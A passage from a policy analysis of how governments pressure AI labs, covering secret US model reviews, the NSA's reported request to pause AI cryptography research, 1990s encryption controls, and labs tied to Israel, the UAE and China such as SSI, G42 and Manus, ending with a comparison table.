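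They also warned that abandoning the draft would leave the government negotiating access through back channels, case by case. On that view, what happened to Fable 5 before the framework was ready is an argument for having one. A lab that has given the NSA a month's access to its model may be less likely to get a surprise letter.

Calling this a licence seems right about the incentives but wrong about the law. Any lab whose model is good at hacking would now be reckless to release it without first talking to the US government, and Kessler wants labs to think so. But the term may be too generous to the government, because a licence states what its holder may do, and Anthropic has only a letter saying that the Commerce Secretary might change his mind.

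### Reviews the public has not heard about

The government may have blocked more models than are publicly known. On 6 December 2026 Axios published *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, which the user interstice copied to the forum LessWrong. The article is mostly about the NSA's concerns over cryptography research, but it also says the agency scrutinises unreleased models, and occasionally slows them, more than the public knows. It compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models".

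Axios gives no source for that sentence, not even an anonymous one, and names no model, lab or date. The writer had spent the week in Washington and San Francisco, so the information probably came from officials or lab staff. The forum post's introduction says the NSA rejected the models, but the article attributes the rejections to the administration as a whole. "Several models" could refer partly to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which the government publicly held back. But "rejected" suggests more than a delay, and all three were eventually released.

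If the claim is true, it considerably strengthens Conner's case. A lab that withdraws a model after the NSA speaks to it privately has in effect applied for permission and been refused. Neither customers nor researchers studying how often the government refuses would know about it.

The article also says Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force". Axios infers that the NSA's hidden role "almost certainly" influenced the choice, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The inference is plausible, since the June order had already given the NSA's director the job of deciding which models are covered. Axios says little about what the task force does.

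Axios called the government's cooperation with the labs "smart, proactive thinking" and argues that no federal agency other than the NSA has the technical staff to test the best models thoroughly. That may well be true, and it would justify having the NSA do the testing, but it is not a reason to keep the number of rejected models secret.

### What a published system would add

The 2007 law under which Israel licenses spyware is public, but its criteria are vague and leave officials plenty of discretion. American labs know even less about the US framework for reviewing new models, because both the test and the rules around it are secret. Vinh Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, thinks defining a covered model is the hardest part of the order to carry out.

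Some secrecy is sensible. If the NSA published its hacking tests, labs could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign intelligence services could study what the agency worries about. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the tests classified but publish a rough threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether to expect a review.

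The government could also give better reasons. When Commerce put NSO on the Entity List, it published its grounds, though not its evidence. In June it gave Anthropic one general sentence about diversion in a private letter, which the public saw only because Bloomberg obtained it. Secret reasons make abuse easy to hide. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee, or that delays a model to help a rival in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but under the present arrangement there might be none even if it had.

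The informal system has been fairly fast. Lutnick's order ran "until further notice", and the framework's only deadline is the 30 days for labs that volunteer, but Fable 5 was back in under three weeks and OpenAI got its approval 12 days after the limited release. New Israeli spyware companies used to wait close to a year for permission to sell. A Commerce spokesman pointed to the quick resolution as a success. Formal review of every frontier model might be much slower. Frazier and Rozenshtein question whether CAISI has the resources for it, citing a recent three-month period in which labs released six models.

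The labs are worst off on appeals. Israel's defence export agency must normally hear a company before suspending its licence, and the company can appeal within the ministry. Spencer Fane found no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal in Lutnick's letter of 30 June. The executive order creates no rights that a lab could enforce in court. Anthropic could have applied for an export licence in June, which would have brought in the State, Defense and Energy departments, but it settled the matter with the government in private talks. OpenAI had no decision to appeal because officials had only made a request.

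Anthropic and Conner want broadly similar laws, which would let the government block a dangerous model through a fair and public process. Conner would make the power temporary, require disclosure, and allow courts and perhaps Congress to overrule its use. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Just Security notes that the executive order rules out an "FDA for AI" but creates part of what one would need, a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

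### Foreign users and governments

A published process might not help users abroad, who have no vote in the United States and little standing in its courts. They lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone else on 12 June, but they had more reason to worry that they would not get it back. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* cites an Axios report that the order covered foreign governments as well as companies and individuals. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and presumably it now needed an American licence to use the model.

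Semafor reported that unnamed European officials and other American allies were frustrated that they now depended on decisions in Washington. Public protests by foreign governments have been hard to find. Axios wrote that the loss of access had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, which is plausible for organisations that were using Mythos to find flaws in their own software. The first institutions allowed back were American, so a European bank had to wait while an American competitor went on fixing its systems.

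Washington was also choosing among foreign customers. According to Semafor, American officials worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China. The concern reportedly involved a telecommunications provider in South Korea, a US treaty ally. If the report is right, a company in an allied country could still lose access to the best models because of its own business ties.

Some analysts expect countries to seek alternatives to American models. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the episode exposed the risk of relying on a technology that the United States can withhold at will, and that governments may turn to Chinese models instead. Stratfor makes a similar prediction about foreign sales. Chinese models are attractive because many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and nobody can switch off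 a copy on a ministry's own servers. But they are some months behind American models, and a security agency trying to find flaws before its enemies do may not accept that delay.

Estonia had a similar experience with Pegasus, when Israel approved a sale and then reversed itself after Russia complained. That reversal affected one government's access to one product, whereas a single letter in June cut off every foreign government that used Anthropic's best models, along with hospitals and software companies in those countries. None of them had done anything to prompt it.

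## The NSA's request to pause AI cryptography research

In the spyware cases, governments mostly decided where a finished product could go, and the June export order did the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In autumn 2026, the NSA reportedly asked the leading labs to stop a line of research into cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure.

### What the labs found

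Much of the encryption on the internet depends on problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but working back from the product to the primes could take it longer than anyone can wait. RSA, an old method still in wide use, relies on this. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut that makes the hard direction easier. It is harder to fix than a coding mistake, which a programmer can patch, because a broken method has to be replaced everywhere it is used.

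On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected methods, which may include RSA. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards use different mathematics because a large quantum computer could probably break the older methods.

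*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The Axios article that interstice copied to LessWrong says the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Both accounts can be true, since an attack that works in theory may still require too much computing power to run.

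A cryptographic weakness that nobody can exploit today still matters for data that must stay secret for decades. According to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later.

There is some doubt about the replacement methods too. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of NIST's new standards. It said the results had no practical consequences today but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The labs, including Anthropic, still urge everyone to adopt the new methods. This is sensible advice, because independent cryptographers considered the lattice attack impractical.

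### From open papers to private talks

In July Anthropic was still publishing this kind of work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to attack a simplified version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at code-breaking, because the world was then choosing its new cryptographic standards.

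According to Axios, private talks between the administration and the labs began in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. In October OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results, which worried some leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*.

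On 2 December, the government issued two public statements that were hard to reconcile. The NSA and two other federal cyber bodies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In its own notice, the NSA described the same findings as "a significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive data, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The second notice was mainly for operators of classified and military networks, which hold secrets for a long time, and this may explain its stronger wording. Many readers missed that distinction, and bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

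The joint statement three days later was partly an attempt to calm people down. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes it as coordinated with the White House, which circulated it alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said the companies had promised to act responsibly in a "historic White House Accord".

### What the companies have confirmed

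Neither lab has publicly confirmed the pause, but both have confirmed that they promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

The labs are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. For internal models, this comes close to describing a pause. But the statement also says, in the present tense, that the labs test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so some work may be continuing.

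The main source for the NSA's request is Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report of 6 December based on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work came almost to a standstill in November. Only one of the two sources said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Google, Anthropic and the NSA did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI pointed to the joint statement.

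The evidence is strongest for OpenAI. On 30 November The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had recently told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (2026), the reporters had seen an internal message. Chen's reported reason was that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", and he might well have feared that without any prompting from the NSA.

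On 3 December, The New York Times connected the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to the NSA. According to Faisal, the newspaper's sources said the agency had asked the labs to confine further work to a small team that coordinates closely with it, which is less than a complete stop. However, one of Reuters' sources described the leading American firms as being at a virtual standstill, and Axios could not tell whether all the labs had agreed to the request. Some kind of pause almost certainly took place, since several news organisations reported it and no company denied it, but it is much less clear how much work stopped.

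No report mentions a legal order or a threat. Anthropic would hardly have needed a threat to know that refusing could have consequences, because by the government's account it had refused a request about Fable 5 in June and then received an export order. The secrecy also seems to have been voluntary, since the talks with the labs stayed secret for months without any known order. Israel, by contrast, needed a gag order to keep its seizure of NSO's files quiet.

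### Clearances, a first look and limits on customers

The NSA is considering more lasting rules and has shown its proposals to AI companies, according to Reuters' sources. People in the industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would see any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking first. The labs would also have to limit commercial customers' use of their models to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

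Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The labs have already begun to do some of what the NSA wants. They promptly reported their findings and are restricting their commercial models. A rule would mainly make these steps compulsory. The restrictions on customers would also affect the independent cryptographers who use commercial models to check whether the new standards are sound.

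The clearance rule would cause the most change inside a lab. The government normally grants clearances only to its own citizens. A Canadian mathematician with permanent residency could therefore lose her place on a cryptography team, even though the deemed-export rules treat her much like an American. Companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign experts or reserve key research for Americans.

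Reuters' second source raised the possibility that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified. They would still remember the proof, but could not lawfully open the file, discuss the result with the colleagues who took it over, or correct a mistake in it. Talented foreign researchers might therefore prefer to work on other subjects or work elsewhere.

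The government's power to do this is uncertain. Classification normally covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it is not clear that this includes a proof that a private lab found with its own computers. Officials could instead make secrecy a condition of a contract or agreement, which a lab might sign to avoid something worse. Security clearances are common for companies doing sensitive government work, but Reuters notes that officials have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

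### Should the research stop?

On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, OpenAI's Sam Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to claim the decision about "who sees what when". Altman had complained about the government's limits on GPT-5.6 in June, but he describes encryption as a special case.

He makes a good argument for public control, because a lab that published a working attack could expose the bank accounts and medical records of people who had never used its products. But his argument does not settle whether an intelligence agency should exercise that control through private requests.

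Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption, according to Axios. This is a good reason for a pause, which would leave less work to steal. The labs are responsible for their own security, and while a model's weights are enormous files, the idea behind a mathematical attack might fit in an email.

But China's labs could find the same weaknesses themselves. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not.

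Soghoian is surely right in the long run, so the dispute is about how much time a pause can gain. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, the pause has already used up most of the lead. The comparison is rough, because a Chinese lab that is 90 days behind in general might not find a particular proof 90 days later.

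Even a much longer lead would end before the switch to safer encryption is finished, and no one can count on keeping the weaknesses secret for that long. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Under a June executive order, federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems, depending on the type of cryptography, and until 2035 to protect the rest.

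Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for careful disclosure and warns against assuming that discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. Cryptographers trust a method because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. If they stop trying, a bad method looks as safe as a good one. She also wants organisations to prepare faster for post-quantum encryption, according to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026).

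The joint statement cites Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. It is odd for two companies to endorse this view if they have just stopped their own research. They probably disagree with the NSA and would rather quote a well-known cryptographer than say so directly.

Her case is strongest for research on the new post-quantum standards. Defenders already know they should replace the older methods, so another attack on one of those would mostly make the work more urgent. An undiscovered flaw in the new standards would do far more harm, because governments and companies are about to spend years installing them. A pause that also stopped the labs from testing post-quantum methods would therefore be hard to defend. Neither Reuters nor Axios says whether the requested pause would stop that testing.

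### The controls of the 1990s

*The New Crypto Wars* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes its title from the popular name for an earlier fight over encryption. For much of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Many sold a strong version at home and a deliberately weak one abroad. In 1993 the Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device designed by the NSA. Government agencies would hold copies of the keys, and few people wanted to buy one.

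The controls failed largely because foreigners could get the mathematics anyway. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for years and then dropped the case. Daniel Bernstein sued the government, which had told him when he was a graduate student that he needed a licence to publish his own encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with him that the licensing rules violated free speech. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before they decided it.

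The weak export versions did harm long after the rules had gone. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into falling back on the old export-grade encryption, which by then was easy to break.

Reuters says that mandatory clearances would be the most stringent American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s. Officials then were trying to keep strong encryption away from foreigners, whereas today they are urging everyone to adopt it while restricting the search for flaws. A company could obey the new rules without selling anyone a worse product.

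Control may also be easier this time, at least for a while. Anyone with a home computer could copy PGP, but the research now in question uses unreleased models that only a few companies have. The NSA can reach most of the leading researchers by calling three firms. That advantage will shrink as other countries' models improve, and the free speech problem that Bernstein raised remains. A rule that stopped a mathematician from publishing a proof, unlike a quiet request, would probably end up in court.

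### Code-breaker and defender

The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks and also intercepts and decodes foreign communications. An unpublished weakness in a popular cipher is useful for both jobs, since the defenders want their own side to stop using the cipher and the code-breakers want everyone else to keep using it. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Soghoian told Reuters that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

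The agency's record supports both possibilities. In the 1970s it helped IBM strengthen a cipher, which became the American standard, against a form of attack that outside researchers did not yet know about. It also favoured keys short enough that a rich attacker could eventually try them all. Decades later it promoted a random-number generator that NIST adopted as a standard and then dropped after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested the NSA had built a back door into it.

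The defenders seem to have prevailed in December. The NSA published its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, according to Axios, and all three labs welcomed its guidance. An agency that cared only about eavesdropping would have kept quiet, because each organisation that upgrades its encryption becomes harder to spy on.

The first-look rule would test this balance more severely. The NSA would learn of a weakness before the companies that could fix it, and possibly before any other government. Even a few weeks' delay could help its code-breakers, who presumably store encrypted traffic, as they accuse America's adversaries of doing. A European bank using the affected cipher would have no way of knowing about the delay.

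The conflict would be smaller if the labs had to inform a civilian body at the same time as the NSA. According to Axios, they have already been reporting their progress to both the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That centre does not conduct surveillance, but it belongs to the same administration and might need the NSA's help to interpret the mathematics.

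## AI labs with ties to Israel, the UAE and China

OpenAI and Anthropic deal mainly with one host state. Other AI companies have staff, owners or suppliers in several countries, so more than one government can put pressure on them. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) works in California and Tel Aviv. G42, an Emirati company, depends on American chips. Manus, founded by Chinese engineers, moved to Singapore and then agreed to be bought by Meta.

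### Safe Superintelligence in Tel Aviv

Ilya Sutskever, who grew up in Israel and was OpenAI's chief scientist, founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company plans only one product, a safe AI far more capable than people. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported in August 2026 that SSI had raised $7 billion and hired more than 50 people for its two offices. It had about 20 employees in 2025, according to CTech.

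SSI has not published how many of its employees work in Tel Aviv. Globes' *AI startup Safe Superintelligence leases Tel Aviv offices* reported in February 2025 that the company had rented at most half a floor of a tower and that the local team would not be very large. Two months later, Globes' *SSI hiring dozens in Israel* (2025) said it was hiring "many dozens" there. That is hard to reconcile with SSI's worldwide headcount, which was just over 50 more than a year later. Employees do not name SSI on social media, and many work from home.

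Globes' *SSI Israel hires first senior researchers* named several recruits in Tel Aviv, including Yair Carmon, a machine learning researcher at Tel Aviv University, and reported that their job was to build the company's first model. An industry executive told the newspaper that everyone worked on a common project, "with no real separation between Tel Aviv and Palo Alto". If that is still true, staff in Tel Aviv presumably have access to SSI's most valuable research.

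That research is almost all the company has. An investor said in August that its first model was days away, but no launch appears to have followed. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it had invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's work, and that SSI's computing power would grow about tenfold.

### What Israel could reach

There is no public evidence that Israeli officials have pressured SSI. They have some legal powers that could affect it, but most are poorly suited to an AI lab.

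SSI's researchers can probably send their work to California without an Israeli export licence, since general AI models are not on the Wassenaar list and the company has no known military customers. Israel could add advanced models to its own controls, which would make it hard for SSI to run a single project across the two countries because routine code sharing might count as an export.

Israel also has some control over inventions and publicly funded research. Its patent law lets the defence minister restrict publication of inventions that matter to security, and Israelis need permission to seek foreign patents on inventions of military value. But a lab as secretive as SSI may not patent much. Companies that accept Israeli government research grants generally need approval to move the resulting know-how abroad, but there is no sign that SSI has accepted such a grant.

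The Israeli army could call up SSI employees who are reservists, as it did with many technology workers after October 2023. A call-up would give the army skilled people for a few months, but no right to SSI's research. It is not publicly known how many of SSI's staff are reservists or served in Unit 8200.

Israel's seizure of NSO's files in 2020 is the most worrying precedent, but NSO was a licensed defence exporter whose files could reveal state secrets. Officials would need a comparable reason to search SSI. If they had one, an order might cover files stored in Israel as well as anything a Tel Aviv employee could open on a server in California. This is conjecture, and an American court might well object.

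Israel also has good reason not to try. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), a draft strategy, counts more than 400 multinational research centres in the country and proposes incentives for foreign companies to expand. None of its main policy measures would create new powers over AI labs. A raid on SSI would probably deter some of the companies the strategy is meant to attract.

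The United States could disrupt SSI more easily. If the Commerce Department sent the company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, most of the Tel Aviv staff would presumably count as foreign persons and lose access to the model they were building.

### The Nimbus contract

Israel's dealings with larger technology companies show what it asks for as a customer. In 2021 it signed a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract, called Project Nimbus, with Google and Amazon. In October 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, described the contract's terms, drawing partly on leaked Finance Ministry documents.

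According to these reports, Google and Amazon are not allowed to suspend Israel's access to their services, even if an Israeli agency breaks their usual terms of use. They must also warn Israel if they give its data to a foreign court or investigator. If a gag order forbids this, the company must pay Israel an amount based on the foreign country's dialling code. It would pay 1,000 shekels for disclosure to the United States (+1) and 3,900 shekels for disclosure to Italy (+39). If it could not reveal even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels.

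Both companies denied evading their legal obligations, and Israel's Finance Ministry denied that the country makes companies break the law. Nobody has shown that either company made such a payment. But it is hard to think of an innocent purpose for a payment code that applies only when a company has been ordered to keep quiet.

The ban on suspending service is the opposite of what Anthropic wanted from the Pentagon. Before the work began, Google and Amazon reportedly gave up most of their power to enforce their own rules. They did so to win a contract, and there is no evidence that Israel threatened them. Microsoft also bid, and sources told the Guardian that the company hurt its chances by refusing some of Israel's demands.

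### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft was therefore freer to act in its own dispute. In August 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Some of the data was in the Netherlands.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled" some services, including cloud storage and AI, to a unit of Israel's Defense Ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the company's review had found evidence supporting parts of the journalists' reporting. Its investigators had looked at Microsoft's business records rather than the customer's files, so the company might not have discovered the problem without that reporting.

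The effect on the surveillance was probably small. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data within days of the August article, and its sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft also kept its other Israeli contracts.

Microsoft refused a powerful intelligence agency without any known retaliation. It helped that Israel is not Microsoft's main host state. Israel could switch to another provider, but it could not tell American agencies and contractors to stop using Microsoft, the way the Trump administration did with Anthropic. SSI might find it harder to refuse, because a large share of its few researchers may live in Israel.

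### G42 and the Emirati state

G42, based in Abu Dhabi, is the UAE's leading AI company. Its owners include the Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala, Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He can raise a matter at the company's board meetings, whereas Israeli officials need a licence decision or a court order to control what NSO does.

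G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, reportedly used to run Pegasus, a subsidiary of DarkMatter, the Emirati company that took over the hacking operation Project Raven. Pegasus analysed large amounts of data and had nothing to do with NSO's spyware of the same name. The chairman of a US House committee on China raised Xiao's link to DarkMatter in January 2024, when he asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42. The link is a fair reason to ask what Xiao knew about Raven, but it does not show that he took part in it or that G42 hacks anyone.

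### What the chips bought

American officials were more worried about China. G42 used Chinese equipment and had Chinese partners, but it wanted the best American chips, which it could not buy without a US licence. In December 2023 Xiao told the Financial Times that the company was moving away from Chinese hardware because "we cannot work with both sides". A fund linked to G42 also sold its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

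Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Brad Smith joined G42's board. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes that the Biden administration supported the partnership. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, one security condition on Microsoft's sales of AI technology to the UAE was that G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. The United States therefore influenced whom a foreign company employed, although it could not order the company directly.

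Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, later told a Democratic congresswoman that G42's Chinese ties had been severed "to the best of his knowledge", according to an article on MEXC. He said American officials had checked thoroughly, but his wording leaves some doubt.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that the approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing centre that G42 is building for OpenAI, was one of the main projects the approval helped, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. G42 had earlier balanced between China and the United States, but it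 now depended heavily on American partners.

### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its export controls on the UAE. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the UAE joined a more favourable group of countries that includes Japan and South Korea. *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (Semafor, 2026) notes that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status.

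The change was narrower for AI chips than for other goods. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips unless every end user is on an approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Emirati state-owned companies are not automatically covered. Anthropic is not on the list, though it may not have asked to be included.

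G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on the list only until 6 April 2027. After that, they will need to apply for approval again unless they have "become U.S. companies". Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define this phrase. It could mean moving the headquarters, selling a majority of the shares, or something else that officials find acceptable at the time.

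According to Al Bayan (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported within days that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. By September, Bloomberg was reporting talks about American ownership of the company. The Next Web observes that American ownership would be a real break, because G42 already had prominent American investors and that had not been enough.

This gives the United States more leverage over G42 than it had over NSO, whose buyers had no promise that American ownership would end the blacklisting. G42 has a written deadline and a reward for becoming American. If it does so, the Commerce Department could act against its headquarters as well as its chip supply, but its data centres and much of its staff would still be in a country where Sheikh Tahnoon runs national security.

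The official reasons for the rule include Emirati help against Iran, investment in the United States and the UAE's own export controls. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return. Critics also point to the Trump family's business links with the UAE. According to a report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, Tahnoon owns and controls MGX, an investment firm that put $2 billion into the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a Trump family business. In the July rule, the US government promises to look favourably on chip licences involving MGX. The investment and the promise are on record, but, as with Israel's Saudi licence, they do not prove a bargain.

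### Chinese limits on travel and foreign deals

China has gone further than the other governments discussed here in restricting people who work in AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway were to report their plans before leaving and brief the authorities when they returned.

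This was reportedly guidance rather than a ban, though few Chinese executives would treat it as optional. That March, The Information reported that some employees of the AI lab DeepSeek could not travel abroad freely and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding their passports. It is less certain that the government ordered this, since a company might hold passports to stop rivals from poaching its staff.

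Under Chinese law, officials can stop a citizen from leaving the country if they decide the trip might harm national security or interests, and a 2017 law requires citizens and organisations to support intelligence work. In the United States, the deemed-export rules can cut off a lab employee's access to a model, but they do not stop the employee from leaving the country.

Manus tested whether a company could escape these powers by moving abroad. The company, which makes an AI agent for tasks such as research and coding, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. In January 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment.

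In March the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China after calling them to a meeting in Beijing. In April China's main planning agency prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to undo it. Meta said the deal had complied with the law.

Manus had moved its headquarters and much of its team abroad, going further than the spyware firms Intellexa and QuaDream, which used foreign subsidiaries. China could still act because the founders were Chinese citizens within its reach and because officials considered the technology Chinese in origin. China may have a legitimate interest in technology developed there, just as the United States does in American chip designs, but a founder who cannot leave the country can do little to dispute the limits of that interest.

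### Two host states or one

A lab with two host states usually has to satisfy both. Permission from Washington would not protect SSI from an Israeli court order, and Singapore's acceptance of Manus did not help the company in Beijing. A second state can also interfere with the first state's oversight, as Israel did when it kept NSO's files from an American court. If SSI caused harm in the United States, investigators might have similar trouble getting records held in Tel Aviv.

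A lab with one host state has simpler obligations but fewer ways to escape that state's pressure. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court because American judges are independent of the defence secretary. DeepSeek has no comparable protection, and its staff may not be able to leave China. How a state treats its companies therefore probably matters more than how many states a company has to deal with.

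A second country can make a lab more independent if the lab can move its work there before a dispute begins. Whether it can move depends on which country controls what it cannot replace. G42 sided with the United States because it could not get equivalent chips elsewhere, and China had power over Manus because it could hold the founders. SSI's headquarters, main investors and chip supplier are all American. If the American and Israeli governments made incompatible demands, SSI would probably give up its Tel Aviv office and try to bring the researchers to California, though Israel could make it difficult for any on reserve duty to leave.

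## How far the spyware comparison holds, and what would protect AI labs

The table below shows how state pressure affected the four parts of a firm's independence in each of the main cases. A dash means the pressure did not clearly affect that part.

| Case | Lever | Customers | Uses | Research and staff | Disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO and Saudi Arabia | Export licence | Refused, then allowed | – | – | – | Israel restored the licence after a call to Netanyahu |
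| NSO and Ukraine | Export licence | Refused | – | – | – | No sale |
| NSO's files, 2020 | Court order and seizure | – | – | – | Blocked | WhatsApp won in 2024 without the full code |
| NSO, 2021 | Entity List | – | – | American supplies need a licence | – | Americans bought NSO, which is still listed |
| Paragon | Federal contract | Chosen to suit Washington | – | – | – | ICE restarted its contract |
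| Hacking Team, 2014 | Catch-all control | Exports halted | – | – | – | Ministry withdrew the order under pressure |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Contract terms, then designation | Lost the Pentagon | Told to drop two bans | – | – | Kept the bans, won one case and lost another |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export order | All cut off | – | Foreign staff lost access | Promised to share threat reports early | Order lifted after 18 days |
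| GPT-5.6 | Informal request | Trusted partners only | – | – | Told officials who took part | Wide release approved 12 days later |
| AI cryptography research | Informal request | – | – | Reportedly paused | Methods withheld | No reported end to the pause |
| G42 | Chip licences | Dropped Chinese partners | – | Cut ties with Chinese engineers | – | Got chips, with a deadline to become American |
| Manus | Exit bans and deal review | – | – | Founders kept in China | – | China blocked the sale to Meta |

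The column on uses is nearly empty because no spyware maker is known to have refused a use its own government wanted. The older cases therefore offer no real precedent for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Microsoft's decision to cut off some services to Unit 8200 comes closest, but Israel was not Microsoft's main host state.

### What the two industries share

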